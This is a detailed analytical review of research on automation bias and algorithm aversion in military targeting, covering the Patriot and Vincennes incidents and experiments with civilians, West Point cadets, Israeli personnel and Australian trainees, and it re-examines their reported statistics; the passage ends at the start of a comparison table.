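The form of the advice also seems to matter. A 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found more bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. Bias also rises when the machine gives no confidence level for each case. By the first finding, a system that proposes a gun to fire at the howitzer carries more risk of bias than one that only draws a box around it.

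"Bias" is the wrong word when an analyst has no time to check the machine. If a commander allows one minute for a check that takes ten, the analyst can only guess or trust the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues place errors caused by an unreasonable workload outside automation bias and consider them wrongful use of the system. That seems right as a matter of blame, since it would be unfair to attribute such errors to a mental weakness in someone who never had a chance to check. In practice, automation bias and an unreasonable workload can occur together. One way to tell their effects apart would be to give the same analysts more time and see whether they open the second image.

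### Somebody else is watching

Psychologists have long known that people try less hard in groups. They clap and cheer more quietly together than alone, and in one experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people who worked alone. Skitka and Mosier suspect that a computer can have the same effect as a human teammate. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made many more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66, higher than the one for trust in the aid's accuracy. Hindsight may explain part of this correlation, since a student who had followed the aid all afternoon might well say afterwards that it had been responsible.

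Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's test of 144 students, who worked as 48 pairs and 48 solo crews. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. If two people each missed 31 percent of the events and watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, or about 0.6 of the six, which is far fewer than the pairs missed.

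The test was not entirely fair to the pairs, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve in the meantime. But staff officers have other work too. A nomination approved by an imagery analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander may have had only one real check, or none, if each of them relied on the others and all of them relied on the machine.

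Making people answerable for the result seems an obvious cure. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tried it with airline pilots in 1998. Imposing accountability from outside had no significant effect on how they performed. Pilots who said that they felt accountable, on the other hand, checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. It's unclear which way this runs. The feeling may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be the kind of people who report it. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that a signature on an approval form makes the signer look harder. (Training people about their own bias did better, at least against commission errors.)

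Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it sounds like a diagnosis but covers several different mechanisms, and that the usual responses, more training and new procedures, don't address all of them. People can look directly at contrary evidence without taking it in, and training them to distrust the machine would not obviously help if they had already looked.

### Patriot, 2003

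The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that follow aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both offer similar modes. Operators can identify every radar track (a moving object the radar follows) by hand, or let the system label tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software picks out the threats and ranks them by priority, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless somebody stops it.

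During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator who could have vetoed the attack confirmed it on a wrongly identified track.

The default mode helps explain why. In guidance from 2002, the Army told crews to fight in automatic engagement mode because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. That reasoning is sound for a missile but poor for an aircraft that may be friendly, where a few more seconds could reveal the mistake. The crews in semi-automatic mode had moved off the default, but they kept the habits of an organisation that treated speed as normal and intervention as the exception.

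Training also encouraged Patriot crews to accept the system's labels. Critics said that it consisted of "rote drills" when it should have exercised judgement. Drills teach operators to respond quickly and correctly to a hostile label, but the faster they respond, the less time they have to ask whether the label is true. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues quote an assessment that crews had learned to trust the system "without question".

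Almost every cause found in the laboratory was present in this case: little time, a good record, a machine with authority and a procedure that divided up the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues add that, according to later investigations, the operators had noticed that the system was unreliable and that some of its displays were wrong, but complied anyway. This makes the case look like strong automation bias. The operators could have been deferring to the machine, but they could also have fallen back on a drill because they had only seconds left.

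Bias was also only one of the causes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It faulted the displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy. More sceptical operators might have saved the aircrew, but the system would still have mislabelled friendly aircraft.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American warship had made the opposite mistake. USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, took it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft.

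That claim is better supported on the aircraft's climb than on its civilian identity. The system measured the climb, and the crew's report contradicted its data. Identifying an aircraft as civilian requires an inference from its course, speed, radio signals and other clues. Aegis can make that inference automatically only when the crew has activated the function; otherwise a sailor assigns the identity. It is therefore safer to say that the crew misreported correct data than that they overruled a correct identification by the system.

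This also makes Vincennes a doubtful case of algorithm aversion, because people have to notice sound advice before they can reject it. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was in the middle of a surface battle, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. They may have taken the radar blip for an approaching fighter because that fit their fears better than a climbing airliner did.

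The Navy's command practice gave priority to human judgment. Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. This should guard against blind faith in a label, but it also gives a mistaken belief more chances to affect the decision, because each sailor passes on an interpretation and the next one may never look at the original reading. The Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had deferred a little more to the altitude data, whereas the Patriot crews needed to rely less on the hostile label.

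These two disasters can't show which service's approach is safer, because both cases are famous for having gone wrong. Comparing the approaches would require knowing how often Navy crews corrected an Aegis error, and how often Patriot's speed stopped a missile that a slower crew would have missed. The death tolls don't show which is safer either, since an airliner carries far more people than a fighter.

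Another weakness in the evidence on Navy training is that Kahn and colleagues rely partly on a manual from 1991, three years after the shoot-down, which can't establish what the Vincennes crew had learned. The manual warns that the equipment used to query an aircraft's identity may malfunction, and tells sailors to gather other evidence. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This instruction shows a preference for firing similar to the one the Army had built into a machine's default mode.

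## Do civilians follow AI advice about whom to kill?

Two disasters, Patriot and Vincennes, are too few to show how often people defer to a machine when lives depend on the answer. Researchers can measure this only with pretend targets, and civilians are much easier to recruit than air-defence crews. In one project, students and online volunteers controlled an imaginary armed drone. In another, about 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

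### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that their drone would fly to twelve destinations, some occupied by violent enemies and the others by civilian allies. The task was to kill the enemies and spare the civilians.

At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared one after another for 0.65 seconds each, with no pause between them. Four were marked with a tick, which meant enemies, and four with a tilde, which meant allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, answer "enemy" or "ally", and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

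A robot then gave its opinion. When it introduced itself, it had said that it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decision was up to the participant. It couldn't actually process images, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whatever the right answer was. The participant answered again, gave a new confidence rating, heard the robot's reaction, and then fired a missile or withdrew. Participants never learned whether they had been right.

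The researchers ran the first experiment in a laboratory with 135 students. Of these, 66 sat near a life-sized humanoid robot and 69 saw the same robot projected on a screen, but the robot's physical presence made no difference to the results. The students changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed and 1.2 percent of the time when it agreed. The second experiment took place online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. They changed 67.3 percent of their identifications after disagreement and 2.2 percent after agreement.

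A human face explains very little of this. Each online participant saw one of three machines. Participants deferred to the animated humanoid in 67.9 percent of disagreements, to a talking box with cameras in 68.9 percent, and to the same box in 65.1 percent when its verdicts appeared only as text. The last figure is the most relevant to a targeting screen, although that box had first explained the task aloud.

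In the laboratory, 72.1 percent of first answers were correct, but only 53.8 percent of final answers were correct after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance. These falls apply only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people nearly always kept their answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. Over all twelve trials, the loss was about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online. UC Merced's press account, *Study* (2024), gives a fall from about 70 to about 50 percent without mentioning that it covers only half the trials.

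The students did keep some of their own judgement. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 46 percent of their final answers after a disagreement would have been correct. The actual figure of 53.8 percent implies that they reversed roughly 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency online, but participants there ended up below the 45 percent or so that equal reversal would have produced. The online experiment is therefore weak evidence that people protect their correct answers.

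The choice to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants went against their own first identification in 61.9 percent of cases in the laboratory and 66.7 percent online. The robot spoke again just before this choice and repeated its disagreement to anyone who had not changed their answer. In both experiments, people who had first answered "ally" were less likely to be swayed than people who had first answered "enemy", so participants resisted bad advice to kill somewhat more than bad advice to spare. This difference probably did not come only from a preference for the safe option, since the researchers had told everyone that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

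### Was it unreasonable to listen?

Someone who isn't sure what they saw has good reason to want a second opinion. Let c be the probability that a person's first answer is right and r the probability that the adviser is right, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. If they disagree on a two-way question, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the person is

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

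If a student is right 72 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time, then after a disagreement the student should estimate a 39 percent chance of having been right, and should switch. If the student knows that the robot is guessing, the chance stays at 72 percent. People should side with whoever is more accurate, so whether they were right to switch depends on how accurate they believed the robot was.

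The online participants rated the robot's ability at this task 3.78 on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), and their own 2.85. Following the robot made sense given those beliefs, but the beliefs were mistaken. Participants had little to base them on apart from the robot's description of itself and a practice trial in which the researchers had programmed it to agree with them. But they gave the ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had already followed it.

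Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have worked out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in about four of the twelve trials, compared with six for the guessing robot. By chance, the good robot would have disagreed six or more times in about one session in six. Students would also have needed to know their own accuracy to use this evidence, and nobody told them what it was.

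Participants also tended to defer to the robot when they were less sure of their first answer, which is a sensible way to use advice. Those who deferred had rated their confidence in that answer at about 49 or 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed.

When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident. This is harder to defend, because the robot was guessing and its agreement was no evidence that they were right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on advice from an algorithm whose workings people can't see, offers a possible explanation. People may cling to their first view, give weight to how confident they already were, and react differently to confirmation and contradiction, rather than treat the advice as evidence of a known strength. If so, useless advice can do harm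 even when it changes no answers, because it makes people more confident in their mistakes.

The drone experiments also don't fit the term "automation bias" well. Jovchevski and colleagues use it for cases where contrary evidence is within reach, and participants had only a memory of a photograph they had seen for less than a second. They trusted the robot more than it deserved, but they had no way to check its advice, unlike an analyst who can reopen the satellite image.

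The biggest gap in the design is the lack of a condition in which a human gave the advice. Participants might have changed just as many answers if the advice had come from a confident stranger.

### Friendly or hostile, in nine countries

The experiment in Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* included a human adviser. In 2022, polling companies ran it with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In China and Russia, they surveyed only city dwellers.

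Participants did the same task that West Point cadets later repeated. They could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback, and then did ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each answer. The five easier real rounds hid part of the aircraft's features, and the five harder ones could hide a feature completely.

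The text described the adviser, either an algorithm or a human analyst, as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". Which adviser appeared and whether its advice was right were both random. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This rate is far lower than in the drone experiments, at least partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with participants and they had no reason to switch. Random advice on a two-way question should contradict people about half the time, so participants gave way in at most about 46 percent of disagreements. The rate would be that high only if nobody switched after the adviser agreed.

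| | Drone, laboratory | Drone, online | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 | about 9,000 |
| Correct without advice | 72% | 65% | 53% (practice rounds) |
| Changed answer after disagreement | 58% | 67% | at most about 46% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 30% | 35% | 23% |

Measured in the same way, the results are closer together than 23 percent and two-thirds suggest.

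The human adviser was about as persuasive as the machine. Participants switched more often for the human analyst when the advisers were described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the algorithm when they were described as still in training. Extensive testing raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points for either adviser. Much of the deference in the drone experiments may therefore be deference to advice in general. Similarly, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months changed their answer to a moral dilemma on its advice, whether it was a robot or a person.

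Most participants in the aircraft experiment also had little skill at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Those who got none right changed their answer on the algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent of the time for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers changed their answer more often when the algorithm was described as well tested (about 20 percent of the time) than when it was described as still in training (16 percent), while the weakest participants treated the two much the same.

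A switch is not necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 of these participants, all university-educated and no older than 25. These young civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials and reportedly rejected correct advice in 45.1 percent. The second figure would make algorithm aversion the much larger problem, but the number of trials casts doubt on it. The 702 people should have had about 780 easier rounds in which the algorithm contradicted them, but the analysis counts 1,592. It may have included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with them. If so, people who were right from the start and kept their answer would count as averse to algorithms.

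### Does a little knowledge make people rely on AI more?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew more to have learned its limits. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident about it.

The researchers gave each participant a score for AI background between 0 and 1. Two quiz questions counted for a fifth of the score, familiarity with AI (such as having heard about it from friends or the news) for two fifths, and experience with programming and AI applications for the other two fifths. In their statistical model, the probability that participants would change their decision on an algorithm's advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent, and then fell to 16 percent at the highest score. For familiarity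 alone, the probability rose from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The 16 percent matches the model's prediction for a score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the published coefficients give about 19 percent, nearly the same as for people with no background. The model's curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but roughly three quarters of the participants scored below 0.32, so the evidence for the fall comes from a small group. In the raw averages the peak comes much earlier, close to the average score of 0.23, so it is unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample included hardly any experts. A high score mostly meant that someone had used AI or heard a lot about it.

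The curve alone doesn't show over-reliance either, because it combines good and bad switches. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* also reports a closer measure, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one. Among participants who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This suggests that those with more background were better at choosing which advice to take. Their knowledge may not be the cause, since people who know about AI may differ in other ways that help with such a task.

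The survey is from 2022, but later improvements in AI don't overturn these results, because the results never depended on a model. "AI algorithm" was only a label in the aircraft experiment, and the robot in the drone experiments couldn't see. The public's knowledge and expectations of AI may well have changed, though, and so may most people's position on the curve. Kahn and colleagues argue that a general sample would give much the same result today because the average person still knows little about AI. That is an assumption, and they concede that the cadets' higher scores in 2025 partly reflect greater exposure to AI tools since 2022.

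No direct replication of the drone experiments has been found from 2025 or 2026, nor has a new run of the aircraft task with civilians. The cadets are the only group known to have repeated the aircraft task. Holbrook's laboratory has since moved on to emergencies in virtual reality. In one of its studies, more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. This fits an earlier finding that people follow even a faulty robot during an evacuation, which Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues cite as their own work in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). But the research teams overlap, so these studies are not independent confirmation.

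### Untrained people and imaginary deaths

The most serious objection is probably that the participants lacked training. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer or knowledge of the subject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that such workers may not represent a system's real users.

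This applies most directly to the online experiments. The students in the laboratory deferred to the AI less often than the online volunteers, but still in most disagreements. Horowitz and Kahn justify using members of the public by arguing that junior personnel identify aircraft and that the public should do so no differently, but the later test with cadets put that assumption in doubt. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

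Nobody could die in these experiments, either. Holbrook's team tried to make up for this by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. Participants said they took the task seriously, but this is weak evidence in the online experiments, because the researchers had excluded anyone who said otherwise. The reluctance to change "ally" to "enemy" is better evidence, because people who didn't care would have had no reason to treat the two answers differently. The aircraft experiment is more open to this objection, because its participants only labelled an aircraft and never had to decide whether to shoot.

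Real danger might make people check an AI system's advice more carefully, because a mistake would kill someone, or rely on it more, because they were frightened and short of time. They might also ignore it. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations in which participants had to shoot or hold fire, and its findings suggest that people don't always consider an AI system's input.

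Holbrook's team deliberately used ambiguous images, testing the difficulty beforehand so that participants would be unsure but not guessing. The reversal rates therefore apply to cases where people are unsure, and the same people would surely have kept their own answer more often with a clear photograph. The aircraft experiment partly addresses this limitation because its easier rounds showed enough to determine the answer, and the switching rate was only about three percentage points higher in the harder rounds. However, the easier rounds may not have felt easy to people who could barely do the practice rounds.

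Participants in both studies gave their own answer before they heard the advice, which may have made them less deferential than they would be at work. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had judged a pair of faces first were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted them. On a targeting screen, the yellow box is there from the start. The virtual-reality drone task in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) is closer to this, because a coloured marker from the AI appears over each object as it comes into view. But both designs may also have encouraged deference, because asking people the same question again immediately after someone has contradicted them hints that their first answer was wrong.

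## Do soldiers defer to AI more or less than civilians?

Only one known experiment compares military participants with civilians on the same targeting task, and the military participants, all cadets, deferred to AI less than the civilians did. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to repeat the aircraft task from the nine-country survey. The 236 who completed it were all taking a compulsory international relations course and received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course marks. The researchers compared them with the 702 young, university-educated civilians from that survey.

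There were reasons to expect soldiers to defer to AI either more or less than civilians. Officers who have to decide quickly may lean on a machine that promises accuracy, and most have little technical knowledge of its limits. But West Point teaches every cadet something about AI, and cadets can expect to use such systems in combat.

The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of the analysed trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials, although both comparisons are easy to misread.

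### The same mistakes divided by different totals

The paper also gives higher rates for following wrong advice, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These rates come from a statistical model, but they are higher mostly because they use a different denominator, not because of the model's adjustments.

The researchers looked for mistakes only in the five easier rounds. An algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with an algorithm, and the 702 civilians about 1,560. The researchers counted 516 and 1,592, so they seem to have included every such round, even those in which the algorithm was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice.

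The model uses only the rounds with wrong advice, which should be about half of the total. That gives 20 wrong switches in 258 rounds for the cadets (7.8 percent) and 143 in 796 for the civilians (18.0 percent), both close to the modelled rates.

These rates still include rounds in which the wrong advice could do no harm because the participant had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. If each group was as accurate in the real rounds, which were easier, cadets' first answers were correct in about 199 of the rounds with wrong advice, and civilians' in about 414.

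| Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with an algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (estimated) | about 10% | about 35% |

The estimates in the last row are rough, because the real rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft. But they come closest to measuring what matters for a targeting cell, which is how often people switch from a correct answer to the machine's wrong one. The cadets do better than the civilians on every measure, although their result is based on only 20 mistakes. The model's 95 percent interval is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians.

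### How much good advice did they reject?

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. The paper reports 229 such rejections by cadets and 718 by civilians. If the algorithm was right in about half of the rounds, both groups rejected roughly nine in ten of its correct recommendations, which is hard to believe.

The count most likely includes people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in the first answer.

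The practice scores allow a rough correction. They suggest that cadets would have been wrong at first in about 59 of the rounds where the algorithm's advice was correct, and civilians in about 382. Subtracting the reported rejections from these estimates leaves 29 switches to the right answer by cadets and 78 by civilians. On this estimate, when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, cadets accepted the advice about half the time and civilians about a fifth of the time.

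The cadets' share is especially uncertain. If chance had given them ten fewer rounds with correct advice, they would have accepted about a third of the corrections. Still, the groups may really differ despite their near-identical 44.4 and 45.1 percent. The researchers had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion and concluded that the data contradicted this. A better count might have supported the prediction. It would also shrink the gap between the two kinds of error. For cadets, 229 rejections against 20 wrong switches would become about 30 against 20.

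### Two sets of switching rates

The paper's summary tables show that cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, and civilians in 23 percent. The text gives figures about half as large, 6.5 and 11.6 percent, with no explanation of why they differ from the tables.

The rates in the text may cover only the easier rounds. The error counts imply that, with an algorithm, cadets switched in about 9 or 10 percent of those rounds and civilians in about 14 percent, which is closer to the text than to the tables. The discrepancy could also come from how the researchers divided the switches. The civilian rates in the text, 12.1 percent with an algorithm and 11.1 percent with a human analyst, add up to the 23 percent in the table, as they would if each were a share of all rounds with advice. The cadets' rates add up to 12.6 percent, a little less than the 14 percent in their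 table, so this explanation doesn't fit perfectly either.

In both sets of figures, cadets switched about 60 percent as often as civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the absolute rates. The 6.5 percent figure is not directly comparable to the switching rates from the drone experiments.

The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Civilians switched almost as often in one case as in the other (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The cadets switched at about the same rate whether the adviser was a machine (6.5 percent) or a person (6.1 percent).

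Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets trust a system when they have good reason to. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was right half the time however the adviser was described. Cadets who put more trust in the adviser described as well tested were relying on an assurance they couldn't check, and an overconfident supplier could give soldiers the same assurance.

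### Military training or something else?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they say they can't prove it. Their model gives little support for the role of AI experience. Cadets scored much higher than civilians for AI background (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), but that score did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so something else about the cadets must account for most of the gap.

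The gap between cadets and civilians may reflect a difference in skill. The civilians did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking a suggestion. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but such adjustments are less reliable when two groups differ this much. A fairer test would compare the cadets with civilians who had learned to identify the aircraft equally well.

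The groups also differed in nationality, which the model does not adjust for. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians also took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025.

The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while agreement among civilians exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. Such opinions don't reliably predict behaviour. Lushenko (2023) pointed out in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they don't trust.

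Cadets also defer at different rates on different tasks. In the moral-dilemma experiment by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, about half of the cadets deferred to their adviser, but they had no guide to check the dilemmas against.

### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

The Israeli study *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, used a task closer to approving an attack than labelling an aircraft is. The researchers built a detailed replica of a targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence on targets from either AI or human analysts in simulated scenarios.

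The researchers asked whether military personnel would defer more to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or defer less because they worried about its limits and who would answer for a mistake. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky adds that they found no evidence of automation bias.

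The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary give the direction of these effects but no approval rates, so they don't show how large the aversion was. With a large sample, there can be strong evidence for a fairly small difference. For example, if an experiment split 1,000 people evenly between the two sources and about half approved the strike, a gap of just over six percentage points would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

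The claim about explanations has the same problem. Participants treated the two sources more alike when they had more detail on what lay behind a recommendation. According to the abstract, explanations reduced the aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that the added information "eliminated the gap". A gap too small to detect may still exist. A reader commenting under Schneier's post also says that the first experiment had no explanatory data and the second did. If the researchers tested explanations that way, they compared two groups of people in two experiments, and some other difference between them could have contributed.

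According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An officer's willingness to approve a nomination may therefore depend partly on feelings about the enemy, which are unrelated to trust in software.

### Preferring people doesn't rule out deferring to machines

The Israeli participants preferred human officers, but this doesn't show that they trusted the machine too little. They may still have trusted it too much.

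Officers can defer less to software than to human analysts and still show automation bias. Suppose they receive 100 strike recommendations from each source, and half of each set rests on bad intelligence. They approve all the sound recommendations, 40 of the analysts' 50 bad ones, and 30 of the software's 50 bad ones. A comparison of approval rates, 90 percent for the analysts and 80 percent for the software, would show algorithm aversion. Yet the officers approved 60 percent of the software's bad recommendations. If they could have discovered the errors by checking, this is automation bias, along with an even stronger bias towards the analysts.

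To rule that out, researchers would have to compare approvals of recommendations they knew to be sound with approvals of ones they knew to be unsound. The West Point experiment did this for aircraft. The published accounts of the Israeli study describe a comparison between sources, which does not rule it out.

Greater aversion when more civilians are at risk could also be sound judgement. Let V be the value that an officer places on hitting a real target, D the expected harm to civilians on the same scale, and q the officer's estimate of the probability that the target is real. The harm occurs whether or not the target is real, so a simple rule is to approve the strike only if

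q·V > D, or equivalently q > D/V

Suppose the officer puts q at 0.9 for a human analyst's recommendation and at 0.8 for the software's. When the expected harm is half the value of the target, both recommendations pass. When the harm is 85 percent of the value, only the analyst's does. The officer's trust in the machine has not changed, but the decision has, because a more harmful strike requires more certainty. (The law on civilian harm is more complicated than this sum, and some officers would refuse to make such a trade at all.)

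If the software is less accurate than the analyst, the officer is right to ask for more before approving its targets. But if the two are equally accurate, trusting the software less is algorithm aversion, and the officer will leave sound targets unapproved because of it.

### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

In the Australian experiments, participants could see the scene for themselves, and software labels apparently made no difference to their decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy, tested in 2024. The trainees came from all three services, most were in their third year, and only four reported any combat experience. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos,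 Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes the same experiments, so the two papers count as one study.

Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. The trainee watched twelve film clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached the team or walked past it and eventually took out a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The trainee could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed firing only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system, and half of these labels were wrong.

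The first 54 trainees made the correct decision in 78.6 percent of the clips with correct labels, 75.9 percent with wrong labels and 78.2 percent with none. The researchers suspected that the film was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. This group was right in 69.4 percent of the clips with correct labels, 72.2 percent with wrong ones and 66.7 percent with none. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round.

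With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts the benefit of a correct label over a wrong one between −5 and +11 percentage points in the clear clips, and between −15 and +9 in the blurred ones. Both ranges are consistent with wrong labels misleading one gunner in twenty.

Ignoring the labels was also reasonable. The researchers had told participants that labels could be wrong, and many participants wrote afterwards that they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. A trainee who saw eight labels, four of them wrong, had no reason to follow any of them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues treat this distrust as evidence that trust in AI is fragile, but people with well-calibrated reliance would also ignore labels this bad. They suggest that future experiments use a system that is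 right 80 percent of the time, and ignoring that system would be a much clearer sign of algorithm aversion.

Many participants felt that the labels had influenced them. In the blurred clips, 37.7 percent of responses about correct labels reported a positive effect and 24.5 percent a negative one. Perhaps the labels helped some people and confused others by about the same amount, or perhaps people imagined the influence. In the trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, by contrast, the professional analysts overlooked an influence that the coin flip had revealed, so self-reports seem to be unreliable in both directions.

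The trainees made many errors that a useful label could have prevented. The researchers conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot, but estimates from their statistical model suggest the opposite. In one group of clear clips, an estimated 94 percent of decisions were correct when a person in military clothing carried a rifle and the label was wrong. When the same person carried an oddly shaped camera, only 32 percent were correct, meaning that about two in three decisions were to shoot.

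The researchers seem to have reached their conclusion by misreading two other figures. They report that trainees in the clear round were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent when they should have fired. Half the clips called for each response, so overall accuracy should have been 82.5 percent, but it was 77.6 percent. The figures fit if 96.1 percent of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9 percent of the decisions to fire were correct. In that case, the trainees fired in about 68 percent of the clips, although only half showed a weapon.

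Trainees who shoot too readily have more to gain from a correct label than trainees who hesitate. They apparently trusted their own eyes even when they were mistaken, and most remained confident in their incorrect decisions.

### What the soldiers did not have to face

None of these experiments closely resembled the conditions of a busy day in a targeting cell. The next table lists the main conditions of each experiment, as far as the published accounts describe them.

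| | West Point | Israel | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 cadets | 2,015 military personnel | 81 trainee officers |
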